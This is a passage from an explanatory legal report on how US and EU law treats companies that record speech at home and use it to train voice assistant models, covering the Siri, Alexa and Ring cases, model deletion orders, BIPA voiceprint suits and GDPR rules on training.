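Apple agreed at the end of 2024 to pay $95 million to settle *Lopez v. Apple*, also without admitting liability. The plaintiffs alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations after accidental activations and that Apple had shared some of them with third parties. The class consisted of people in the United States who owned or bought a Siri device and experienced such an activation during a private conversation between September 17, 2014, and December 31, 2024. They could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices.

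Neither settlement is known to have changed how Apple or Google trains its models. Apple's agreement required it to confirm that it had deleted Siri recordings from before October 2019, and to explain on a web page how people opt in to "Improve Siri". It did not require Apple to retrain or withdraw any model already trained on those recordings. The reported terms of Google's settlement concern money. Both companies introduced their opt-ins for human review in 2019, years before either settled.

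### Illinois protects the voice itself

Unlike wiretap law, which covers conversations, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, fingerprints and scans of a person's face, hand or eye. Before collecting a voiceprint, a private company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It must also publish a policy on keeping and destroying the data. The company may not profit from a person's voiceprint, and it may not disclose the voiceprint without consent. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

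The main test for voice assistants is *Wilcosky v. Amazon*, which began in 2019 and concerns Alexa's voice ID. To enrol, a person reads several phrases aloud into the Alexa app. The setup screen explains that voice ID lets Alexa learn the user's voice, and it asks the user to authorise "the creation, use, improvement, and storage of your voice ID". The plaintiffs say Amazon never told them on any screen that it was making a voiceprint or collecting biometric information. Maatman and Zmick's *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed* reports that in November 2023 the court took a strict view of the act's notice requirement.

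Two years later Judge Franklin Valderrama certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 27, 2014. Amazon had admitted that about 1.18 million Alexa users with an Illinois billing address enrolled in voice ID between October 2017 and June 2023. Valderrama reasoned in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that everyone had seen the same disclosures, so the court could decide whether they were adequate for the whole class at once. The other household members in *Garner* had no such uniform disclosures, because being recorded after a false wake involves no enrolment.

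Amazon's two main defences are in tension. It denies that voice ID creates voiceprints in the legal sense, but it also argues that users consented, citing a survey in which about 87% of participants believed, after seeing its disclosures, that Amazon collected a biometric voiceprint. Both defences could be true if most people are wrong about what Amazon collects. Valderrama left these questions for a later stage, because certifying a class doesn't decide who is right.

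He did exclude one of the three plaintiffs, Michael Gunderson, from representing the class, because Gunderson had enrolled in voice ID in October 2022, when he was already suing Amazon over it. As with Tesoriero, what Gunderson had learned from the lawsuit counted against him.

If every enrolled user were entitled to $1,000, Amazon would owe about $1.2 billion, and at $5,000 each it would owe $5.9 billion. The total could be higher if the court found breaches of several parts of the act, or much lower, because judges have discretion over these damages. Even so, sums this large give Amazon a strong reason to negotiate. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) reports that a first mediation failed in February 2026 and that the federal appeals court refused in March to hear Amazon's challenge to the class. The court scheduled a second mediation for October 29 and ordered a report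 on settlement talks by November 5. No outcome of those talks appears to have become public by early December.

### Does training a model collect a voiceprint?

The voice ID case is about a feature that recognises particular people and doesn't address the use of the same voices to train a model. *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) reports that a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and voice actors raised that issue in May 2026, when they filed nine class actions against technology companies. Their lawyers, Loevy + Loevy, list the defendants as Adobe, Alphabet and its subsidiary Google, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The OECD's *Tech Giants Sued for Using Voice Data to Train AI Without Consent* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry, also covers the suits, but its date of August 20 is not the filing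 date.

Loevy & Loevy's *Rogers v. Amazon Complaint* (2026) alleges that Amazon trained its speech-generating models on hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech and extracted the speakers' voiceprints in the process, without notice or a written release. According to the complaint, these models power Alexa+, the Nova Sonic speech model and Amazon's automated audiobook narration. The lawyers argue that training encodes the voiceprints in the models' weights; they don't claim that Amazon keeps them in a separate file. They want the court to order Amazon to destroy or retrain the models.

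The six plaintiffs base their claims on professional work, such as news broadcasts, podcasts and audiobooks. They don't allege that Amazon trained on recordings of them at home. The complaint describes Alexa as a product that uses the models. It also cites the voice ID case and a federal case over children's recordings as signs that Amazon knew its duties. These are still allegations, and Amazon may dispute all of them.

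Much depends on what counts as a voiceprint. If a model can reproduce a particular narrator's voice, it is natural to say that it has kept something that identifies the narrator. That is harder to say of a model that has blended hundreds of thousands of speakers and can't imitate any one of them on request. It is harder still to say of a speech recognition model, which is designed to produce the same text whoever is talking. As far as the public record shows, home recordings have mostly been used to train speech recognition models.

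If a court applied the theory to home recordings, companies would have more trouble than under wiretap law, because the act requires a release from the speaker or someone legally authorised to act for them. An account holder who tapped "agree" could not easily sign for a neighbour who was recorded.

### When a vendor counts as an eavesdropper

Another California wiretap provision, Section 631, prohibits outsiders from listening in on a communication without the consent of everyone involved. The parties to a conversation don't count as eavesdroppers under this provision, so a pizza shop isn't eavesdropping when a customer calls it. But if the shop has hired another company whose software answers or transcribes the call, a court has to decide whether that company is more like a tool the shop uses, such as a tape recorder, or an outsider listening in.

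Federal judges in California have differed on whether a vendor that records communications for a client is an eavesdropper. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the judge treated a vendor that recorded only for its client as an extension of the client, and so not as an eavesdropper. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge applied what lawyers call the capability test, under which a vendor counts as a third party if it is capable of using the communication for its own purposes, even if it has never done so.

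*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied the test to AI training. People who had phoned Verizon and other companies sued Google, whose software processed the calls. Google argued that its contracts did not let it train models on the calls without its clients' permission. The judge let the case go ahead because Google's ability to use the calls to improve its own AI was enough at that stage.

One practical argument for the capability test is that callers can't see what a vendor does with a recording, and by the time a lawsuit uncovers misuse, the vendor may already have trained a model on it. But almost any cloud company could technically reuse the data it handles, so a broad reading of the test would treat vendors as eavesdroppers even when they only provide the service. Promising not to train on calls would also do little to protect a vendor if it still counts as capable of doing so because the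 client can waive the promise.

Recent rulings have differed. In August 2026, a federal judge in California let people who had attended online meetings pursue claims of third-party eavesdropping against Otter.ai, whose software transcribes meetings (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). Earlier that summer, another judge ruled without a trial for the pizza chain Papa John's and its call-centre contractor, Cognizant. That decision might shape future suits under state wiretap laws, according to *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (California Courts, 2026).

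For an ordinary request to Alexa, the capability test changes little, because Amazon is itself the party the person is talking to. The test could matter a great deal for a smart speaker whose maker sends the audio to another company for transcription. If that company could train its own models on the audio, a Californian who spoke to the device might have a claim against the company, even if it had never done so.

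### California's smart speaker bill

California law requires manufacturers of televisions with voice recognition to tell users about the feature prominently during setup. They may not sell, or use for advertising, any recordings they collect to improve the feature. AB 1262, introduced in the state assembly in 2021, would have extended these protections to smart speakers, but it did not become law.

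In any case, the television law it was modeled on does little to limit training. That law restricts selling the recordings and using them for advertising, but it doesn't stop manufacturers from collecting them to improve voice recognition.

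## What happens when a company keeps or uses recordings unlawfully?

Private lawsuits over home recordings have so far ended in either payments or no remedy. The US government can ask a court for further remedies, including orders to delete recordings or destroy models trained on them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought its best-known case about speech in the home in 2023, over Alexa's recordings of children.

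The law protects children's recordings more strictly than adults'. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) and the FTC's rule based on it, a company needs a parent's permission to collect personal information from a child under 13. It must delete the information if the parent asks, and may keep it only as long as is reasonably necessary. A recording of a child's voice counts as personal information even without a name attached.

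### The Alexa children's case

Amazon launched an Echo speaker for children in May 2018. A year later, campaign groups filed a complaint with the FTC. They had filmed a child asking Alexa to remember that she was allergic to walnuts. An adult then tried to delete everything the device had stored about her, but the information about the allergy remained, according to Courthouse News. Amazon had told Congress that it kept children's recordings until a parent deleted them, The Intercept (2019) reported.

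The Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf on May 31, 2023. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to the department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). By default, Amazon kept their recordings and transcripts indefinitely, even if a child had not used the profile for years.

Amazon said it kept children's recordings indefinitely to respond to their commands, let parents review old recordings, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping recordings forever. Amazon's research mostly supports the government on speech recognition. Its researchers designed ILASR to train on new recordings without storing them. They found that adding older recordings helped only a little, which is a weak reason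 to keep a child's voice indefinitely.

The complaint also alleged that deletion didn't work as parents expected. Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript in other databases, where it could still use the text to improve its products. The "play" button and the text both disappeared from the parent's screen, so the parent had good reason to think Amazon had deleted both the audio and the transcript.

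For about a year from August 2018, 30,000 Amazon employees could open Alexa users' recordings, far more than the thousands of reviewers the press described in 2019. About half of those employees had no business need for access.

Children pronounce words differently from adults, and the government called their recordings a "valuable data bank" for training Alexa to understand them. The government didn't say how many hours Amazon had. If each of the 800,000 children made ten five-second requests a month, Amazon would gain about 133,000 hours of children's speech a year, 19 times the labelled set its researchers used in 2019.

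Amazon disputed the claims and denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching Alexa for children, and that it required verified parental consent. Parents could delete recordings or choose not to save any. Amazon confirmed that it otherwise kept recordings until parents deleted them, partly to let parents see how their children used Alexa and partly to improve its services.

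Amazon settled without admitting the allegations, so no court decided who was right. But its defence depends on parents taking action, while the rule limits how long a company may keep the data whether or not they do. The FTC made this point in its advice to other businesses after the case, and also told them not to secretly use customers' data to feed their algorithms. Three of its commissioners added that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law", according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023).

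### What Amazon had to do

The duties come from the Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), which Amazon agreed to:

| Duty | Deadline or duration |
|---|---|
| Pay a $25 million civil penalty | Within 7 days |
| Find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the child's information, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again | Process in place within 6 months; deletion within 90 days of finding a profile |
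| Delete voice and location data when a user asks, and a child's data when a parent asks | No end date |
| Not use deleted information to create or improve any "data product", including models | No end date |
| Not mislead users about what Amazon keeps, who has access to it and how to delete it | Permanent |
| Publish why Amazon collects voice and location data and how users can have it deleted | Within 90 days |
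| Post a notice about the case in Alexa's FAQs and on the dashboard for parents | Within 30 days, for 6 months |
| Run a privacy programme for location data from the Alexa app | Within 90 days, for 20 years |
| Have a vice president certify compliance | Every year for 10 years |
| Report to the FTC on compliance, give managers copies of the order, and record complaints and deletion requests | First report after one year; the rest for 10 years |

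The privacy programme, the longest of the dated duties, covers location data but not voice recordings.

The most important duty for training is the ban on using deleted information, which applies to any model that Amazon creates or improves after processing the deletion. Under the order, the ban "does not limit" Amazon's use of anything it created earlier. If Amazon trains a speech recognition model on a child's recording on Monday and the parent deletes the recording on Tuesday, Amazon can keep using Monday's model. Amazon could arguably also use that model to train a new one, passing on some of what the first model learned from the child.

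The ban also has a gap for adults. The order doesn't treat a recording or transcript as "voice information" if Amazon can't reasonably link it to other personal information. Amazon can therefore keep an adult's words and train on them once it has thoroughly disconnected them from the account. Its current practice of keeping some de-identified copies after deletion is consistent with this. A child's audio remains covered because the order treats a child's voice itself as personal information.

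The ban also contains a drafting mistake. It refers to deletions under Sections I, IV(A) and IV(B), but Section IV deals with public disclosures, and the duty to honour deletion requests is in Section III. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2023) entered the order in July without correcting this. The parties almost certainly meant Section III, and the FTC describes the ban as covering customers' deletion requests. Still, Amazon's lawyers could use the error in a dispute over the ban's scope.

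### From a fine to destroying the model

A fine has the least effect on training, because the company can pay it and keep the data and the models. Amazon's $25 million penalty came to about $31 per child profile. According to the complaint, Amazon's annual revenue was more than $380 billion, so the company took in the amount of the penalty in about 35 minutes. If the recordings had all been of adults, there might have been no penalty, because the government can seek one when a company breaks a specific rule, such as the children's rule, but generally not for a first deceptive or unfair practice.

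Deleting the data does more, because the company can then no longer leak the recordings or train on them again. A ban on using deleted data adds protection only if copies survive, as Alexa's transcripts did.

The strongest remedy is a model deletion order, which requires the company to destroy models or algorithms built from data it obtained or kept unlawfully. The company loses what it gained from the data as well as the data itself. The Alexa order imposed the fine, the data deletion and the ban, but did not require the company to destroy any models.

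The FTC sued Ring, Amazon's home camera company, on the same day, and in that case it did obtain an order to delete models. According to the FTC, Ring had let any employee or contractor view customers' private videos, and one employee had watched thousands of videos of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring had also used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent, relying on a passage in its terms that let it use recordings for "product improvement and development".

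Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds, and the FTC sent out more than $5.6 million of it in April 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2024). The settlement order, *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023), also required Ring to delete within 30 days all recordings from before March 2018 that its staff had reviewed and annotated for research and development. The order covers audio as well as video. Within 90 days, Ring also had to destroy data describing customers' faces and any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from that review and annotation.

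Ring could keep a model if destroying it was "technically infeasible", but its chief executive then had to explain why in a sworn statement. Ring had to send its statements to the FTC but not publish them, so outsiders can't tell how many models it destroyed, if any. The FTC says Amazon bought Ring in February 2018, so the order covers only recordings made before the purchase or within weeks of it. By 2023 Ring had probably replaced many of the models trained on those recordings.

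The Ring order also applies only to models built from human annotations. If a regulator used the same wording in a smart speaker case, the new order might not cover models trained on machine-labelled or unlabelled audio.

The government had already required model deletion in a case about children's data. In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled claims that its weight-loss app Kurbo had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

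The Kurbo case relied on the same children's law, so the law alone can't explain why Amazon kept its Alexa models. One likely reason is that the government accused Kurbo of collecting children's data unlawfully from the start, whereas its main complaint about Alexa was that Amazon kept recordings too long. Many of the recordings behind Alexa's models were probably lawful when Amazon trained on them. Another possible reason is that destroying Alexa's speech recognition models could have disabled the assistant on tens of millions of devices, whereas destroying Kurbo's algorithms affected one app. If regulators weigh disruption in this way, they are least likely to order the destruction of models at the companies that hold the most recordings.

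### Why one person's speech is hard to remove from a model

A household that makes 100 five-second requests a month produces about 1.7 hours of audio a year, less than two millionths of a million-hour training set. Because all the recordings shape the same weights, removing this household's influence exactly would mean training a new model on the other 999,998 hours. The new model would almost certainly perform the same as the old one.

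Engineers can reduce the amount of retraining by planning for deletion. They could split the million hours into ten groups, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. A deletion request would then require retraining only one model, on a tenth of the data. But each model would learn from less speech, and in Amazon's 2019 experiments, 100,000 hours of unlabelled audio gave little more than half the improvement of a million hours. Combining the models would recover some of that loss, but the company would have to run ten models for every spoken request.

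Faster, cheaper methods adjust the finished model to weaken the influence of particular recordings, but it is difficult to prove that they worked. It is harder for a regulator to check whether a trace of one child's pronunciation remains in millions of weights than to check whether a file is gone from a server.

Some privacy-protecting training methods make exact removal even harder. If a company deletes every recording within minutes of training on it, it can't later leave out one household's speech and retrain the model on the rest, because the other recordings are gone too. It could only go back to a version of the model saved before the household's first recording, and would lose everything the model had learned since.

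Teacher-student training causes a different problem. Suppose a company trains a teacher model on unlawfully kept recordings, then uses it to label a million hours of lawful audio for training a student model. The student benefits from the unlawful recordings without ever processing them. An order to delete the teacher would have to cover such student models explicitly, or the company could comply and still keep most of that benefit.

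For these reasons, a regulator usually has to either leave a model in use or order all of it destroyed, even if only a small share of its training data was unlawful. Destroying it may still be worthwhile as a deterrent, since a company that expects to lose a model has a strong reason to check its data first. But Ring only had to destroy models that it could reasonably identify as coming from the recordings, and a company that didn't track which data went into which model might find very few. An order that also required the company to track this for future models would make later deletion orders easier to enforce.

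### The children's rule since 2025

The FTC amended the children's rule in 2025. After the new administration froze unpublished rules in January, the FTC approved the amendments again, with minor changes, under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson. They took effect on June 23, 2025, but companies had until April 22, 2026 to meet most of the new requirements, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman (2025).

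The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, now lists voiceprints as personal information, alongside recordings of a child's voice. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by deleting a child's audio and keeping the voiceprint.

The rule now explicitly bars companies from keeping children's information indefinitely. Each company must publish a policy that states why it collects the information, its business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. Amazon's 2023 position, that it keeps a child's recordings until a parent deletes them, would not meet this requirement. But the rule sets no maximum period, so a company could choose several years and argue that it needs that long to improve speech recognition.

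Under the amended children's privacy rule, a company must get a parent's separate consent before disclosing a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which explains the amendments, that disclosures to "train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. The rule itself doesn't mention AI. Because separate consent applies only to sharing with others, a company that trains its own models needs ordinary parental consent, and must state the purpose and a timeframe for deletion in its notice.

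If the maker of a talking toy sends children's speech to a vendor for transcription, it doesn't need separate parental consent as long as the vendor uses the speech only to help the toy answer. If the vendor also trains its own models on the speech, the maker needs that consent, and it can't bar a child from using the toy because the parent refused. The children's rule depends on what the vendor does with the speech, unlike the capability test that some California judges apply to wiretap claims, which depends on what the vendor could do with it.

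Companies can process a child's request without parental consent if they collect nothing but the audio, use it only to respond and delete it immediately afterwards. A company that also trains on the audio can't rely on this exception, however quickly it deletes the file.

The rule applies only to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know they are collecting information from a child. It may not protect a seven-year-old who talks to the family's ordinary Echo without a profile. If a company's reviewers label speakers as children, as Google's did in 2019, a parent could argue that the company does know.

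Second, the rule defines deletion as removing information so that the company no longer keeps it in a form it can retrieve in the normal course of business. A speech recognition model isn't designed to play back old recordings, so a company can probably satisfy the rule by deleting a child's files and still use the model it trained on them.

In September 2025 the Justice Department, again acting for the FTC, sued Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys, alleging that its app let another company's software collect children's locations without their parents' consent. The case was about location data, so it is weak evidence of how the government would treat a toy that records speech. In the same month the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about companion chatbots and their effects on children. It asked what the companies do with personal information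 from the conversations, among other things, but did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

### Changing the terms afterwards

A company that collected children's recordings for one purpose needs the parent's consent before making any material change in how it uses them. If a parent agreed only to let a toy answer questions, the maker would have to ask again before training a model on recordings of the child. It is less clear whether the company must ask again if the original notice mentioned "improving our services". In the *Garner* case, Judge Lasnik read similar wording broadly enough to cover other Amazon products, though he was applying Washington's consumer law to adults.

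No equivalent rule covers adults, so the FTC has to rely on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024, its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. This staff guidance doesn't bind courts.

The warning is most relevant to old recordings. If someone accepted terms in 2019 that didn't allow a use, new terms posted in 2026 are a poor basis for using their 2019 speech that way. The warning applies less clearly to an announced change that covers only future recordings. Meta, for example, emailed owners of its glasses about its 2025 change to voice storage.

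Ring has to meet a stricter standard when it asks customers to let its staff review their recordings for purposes such as research. It must explain the review separately from its terms of service, and the customer must clearly agree. Accepting general terms or closing a pop-up doesn't count as agreement. If the same standard applied to training on speech from smart speakers, Amazon's default storage and Google's Home History would both fail it, but the order binds only Ring.

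## What does European law require?

Two European laws cover speech recorded at home. The ePrivacy Directive controls access to the device, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Unlike the US federal Wiretap Act, neither requires proof that the company meant to record a conversation. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) explain how both laws apply. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, which make up the board, interpret the law.

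A made-up example shows how the rules fit together. Clara is having dinner at a friend's flat in Lyon and mentions that she has started taking antidepressants. The friend's smart speaker wrongly detects its wake word and sends ten seconds of the conversation to the manufacturer. A reviewer transcribes the recording, and the company later trains a speech recognition model on it. Clara has never had an account with the company.

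### Consent to use the device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get consent before it stores information on someone's device or reads information already there. A smart speaker briefly holds sound in its memory, so the rule applies when the company retrieves that sound. The company doesn't need consent to transmit a communication or to provide a service that the user explicitly requested, such as a weather report.

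Clara requested nothing, and the EDPB considers it "highly unlikely" that either exception covers an accidental activation, or that such an activation could count as consent. The EDPB also expects companies to attribute consent to specific users, and to process the data of people without accounts only to carry out their requests. On this reading, any consent Clara's friend gave during setup did not cover Clara, and the company had no right to collect her words, whatever it did with them later.

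This seems to make every false wake a breach, although all wake-word detectors make errors. The EDPB knows that developers often set a low threshold on the device and rely on the server's check, but it doesn't tell them to abandon that design. Its practical advice is about what to do once they discover a mistake.

The directive also covers storage on the device. A company that saves near-activations on a speaker for federated learning therefore arguably needs consent too, even if the audio never leaves the house. Google's setting for this is off by default, which is consistent with a consent requirement.

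### A lawful basis for training

The GDPR separately requires a lawful basis for each use of personal data. For training, a company might try to rely on its contract with the user, on consent or on its own legitimate interest.

A contract covers what the company must do to answer the account holder's request, such as transcribing it and composing a reply. The EDPB does not generally accept a contract as a basis for improving the service, because the assistant already works out of the box. In one of its examples, a user has to repeat a command three times, and the company needs another legal basis to add the recordings and corrected transcripts to its training set. A clause about improving services, like the one Judge Lasnik read broadly in *Garner*, would therefore not be enough, and Clara has no contract with the company in any case.

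Consent has to be specific, so people should be able to agree to human review, for example, without also agreeing to voice identification. The company must also be able to prove that they agreed.

Legitimate interest allows a company to use data without consent if it has a good enough reason. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked how this applies to AI models, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gave the answer in December. The company has to pass three steps:

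1. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. Using the data must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would serve the purpose.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

Improving speech recognition would probably pass the first step. Necessity is harder to show, because the company could train on recordings from people who opted in, as Apple and Google do with audio. The company might reply that people who opt in are not typical users.

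How good an alternative has to be is disputed. The EDPB refers to alternatives that would work "just as effectively", but in a footnote it quotes an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice who thought an alternative need only perform adequately. A model trained on volunteers' speech could easily meet the adviser's standard but not the EDPB's.

The third step clearly goes against the company. Authorities consider how private the information is, whether the person is a customer, and what the person could reasonably expect. Clara was talking to a friend about her health and had no reason to expect that anyone else would hear it. The company has a much better case when an account holder sets a timer after reading a clear notice about training. However, the EDPB warned in 2021 that companies can't use a legal basis under the GDPR to get around the consent that the ePrivacy Directive requires.

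If a reviewer recognises a false wake, the EDPB says the company should immediately delete the recording and all associated data, and not use them for any purpose. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, it allows a company to keep accidental recordings if it has a valid basis for each use. In Clara's case, both rules lead to deletion. In 2019, however, the reviewers transcribed many accidental recordings.

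A company can delete recordings from false wakes only if it finds them, and Samsung's tests suggest that it would miss many. The recordings it misses have no better legal basis than the ones it finds.

### Using the recording for something else

The GDPR also restricts the reuse of data for purposes incompatible with the original one. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, a company has to consider how closely it is connected to the original, the context in which the data was collected, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences of reusing it, and any safeguards.

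The EDPB says that, from the user's point of view, an assistant processes speech only to interpret a query and respond. Correcting a misheard word is fairly close to that purpose, but training a general-purpose generative model is much further from it, even if the company describes both as improvement. There is hardly any basis for this comparison with Clara's recording, because the company had no valid purpose when it collected the speech.

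Reuse also changes a company's legal role. If a bank lets customers manage their accounts by voice, the bank is responsible for that service, and the assistant's maker may only process requests on the bank's behalf. But if the maker also uses those requests to improve its own speech recognition, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own lawful basis. The European rule depends on the purposes a vendor actually pursues, whereas the test in some California wiretap cases is whether the vendor is capable of using the data for its own purposes.

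### Health information and voices

The GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Clara's remark about antidepressants is health data, so even a strong legitimate interest would not by itself permit training on it.

Her remark could also affect the recordings around it. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item makes it unlawful to process the whole set, unless an exception applies. The EDPB cites this ruling in its opinion on AI models, though it leaves sensitive data out of its analysis.

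In any large set of assistant recordings, some of those made by false wakes would almost certainly touch on health, religion or sex. Read literally, the ruling could then prohibit training on the whole set without explicit consent. A company could answer that each recording is a separate file, so it can remove the sensitive ones, but this defence depends on how reliably it can find them.

Voice data can also be sensitive data. The EDPB calls it "inherently biometric", but the stricter rules for sensitive data apply when a company uses it to identify a particular person. Ordinary training of a speech recognition model doesn't do this. A company that identifies users by voice must get explicit consent from each enrolled user and offer them another way to identify themselves.

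To recognise an enrolled user, however, a smart speaker may have to compare that person's voiceprint with the voice of everyone who talks nearby, including Clara. This complicates Google's promise not to train on guests whom Gemini for Home can't identify, because the system has to analyse a guest's voice to tell that the guest isn't a known user.

The EDPB prefers that assistants run voice identification only when a user starts it, for example by saying "identification". It also recommends creating, storing and matching voiceprints only on the device, whereas Amazon stores them in the cloud. If Google checked voices only on request, it would do less biometric analysis of guests but have more trouble keeping their speech out of its training data. The guidelines don't resolve that conflict, but they suggest removing background voices from recordings, which would help guests under either design.

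### What a guest can ask for

People without an account have the same rights as the account holder. According to the EDPB, they should be able to use simple voice commands to get a copy of their data and have it deleted. The company must also inform them no later than when it starts processing their speech, which the EDPB admits "could be especially difficult to fulfil in practice".

Clara probably doesn't know that the recording exists. If she did, she would have to request a recording stored under her friend's account. To find it, either the friend would have to look for it or the company would have to compare voices, which would mean more biometric processing. The same problem kept other household members from suing Amazon as a class in *Garner*. The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra information just to identify someone, so Clara's rights may be of little use in practice.

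If the company relies on legitimate interest, Clara can also object to the training. The company then has to stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her rights. The EDPB adds that legitimate interest doesn't excuse a company from deleting voice data on request.

Companies must limit how long they keep recordings even if no user asks for deletion. The EDPB says that keeping recordings indefinitely violates the GDPR's limit on storage, and that offering a delete button doesn't remove a company's duty to set a retention period. If Amazon applies its usual default for Alexa recordings in Europe, it is at odds with the EDPB's guidelines. The European limit also protects adults, unlike the similar limit in the US children's rule.

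### When a model still contains personal data

When someone withdraws consent, the company may no longer train on that person's recordings, but the European Data Protection Board says the company doesn't have to delete a model it has already trained. The court order on Alexa makes a similar distinction. Clara never consented, though, so the company can't defend its model by saying the training was lawful at the time.

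The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, but the EDPB's position is that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, a company has to show that, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and an insignificant risk of someone obtaining it by querying the model, even by accident. The assessment covers all the methods people are reasonably likely to use.

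A generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate that person's voice can never pass this test. A speech recognition model is more likely to pass, because it transcribes new audio and isn't designed to reveal anything about its training data. Authorities would still look at how distinctive the training records were, who can access the model and how it performed in simulated attacks, though good results prove resistance only to the attacks the company tried.

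The ratio of training data to model weights can also be part of the evidence. Amazon's 2019 student model, for example, was trained on about 150 seconds of speech per weight, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of the audio. But little can be inferred about any particular person from an average, and the model might still have retained one unusual name or phrase.

The EDPB distinguishes three situations in which a company trained a model unlawfully:

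| State of the model | Who uses it | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Contains personal data | The company that trained it | The authority decides case by case whether the use is unlawful too |
| Contains personal data | Another company | That company should have checked whether the training was lawful, more thoroughly if the use is risky |
| Anonymous | Either | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its use |

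The last row is probably the most relevant to speech recorded at home. A company could train a speech recognition model on thousands of conversations like Clara's, show that the model is anonymous and keep using it. The order against Ring, by contrast, covered models developed from the recordings whether or not they retained any personal data.

European authorities can still punish the training itself. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a legal commentary, notes that they may impose fines and order the deletion of a training set or even a model. Their measures must be proportionate, and a company would surely argue that destroying an anonymous model protects nobody. The strongest reply is that deletion would deter unlawful training, an argument that also applies to the American deletion orders.

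### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon make it easier to train AI on personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and other digital laws. The national governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Their text would add an article to the GDPR stating that companies may process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest to develop or operate AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but that the law on this has been disputed. The new article, which is not yet law, would settle the dispute in their favour. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions then have to negotiate a common text with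 the Commission. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

Supporters present the package as a way to simplify the rules and cut costs. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, so it is weak evidence for the article on AI training. A better argument for the article is legal certainty, which would help small developers that can't afford years of litigation. The governments also left some protections unchanged, including the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

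Critics see the article as a blanket permission. The Austrian privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" in *AI*, its statement on the governments' vote. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, warned in September that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that the Commission proposed the package without a full assessment of its effects.

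For Clara, the new article might change less than either side suggests. It refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes the necessity and balancing steps. Training on her recording should still fail those steps. The greater risk is that companies and courts treat the article as a sign that AI training normally passes.

Other parts of the package could matter more for voice assistants. The Commission's original proposal included an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite efforts to keep it out. This exception could protect a company that overlooked Clara's remark about antidepressants. Any change to the consent rule for devices would also matter, because the directive currently stops the company before it has a recording to train on.

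### Who has enforced the rules?

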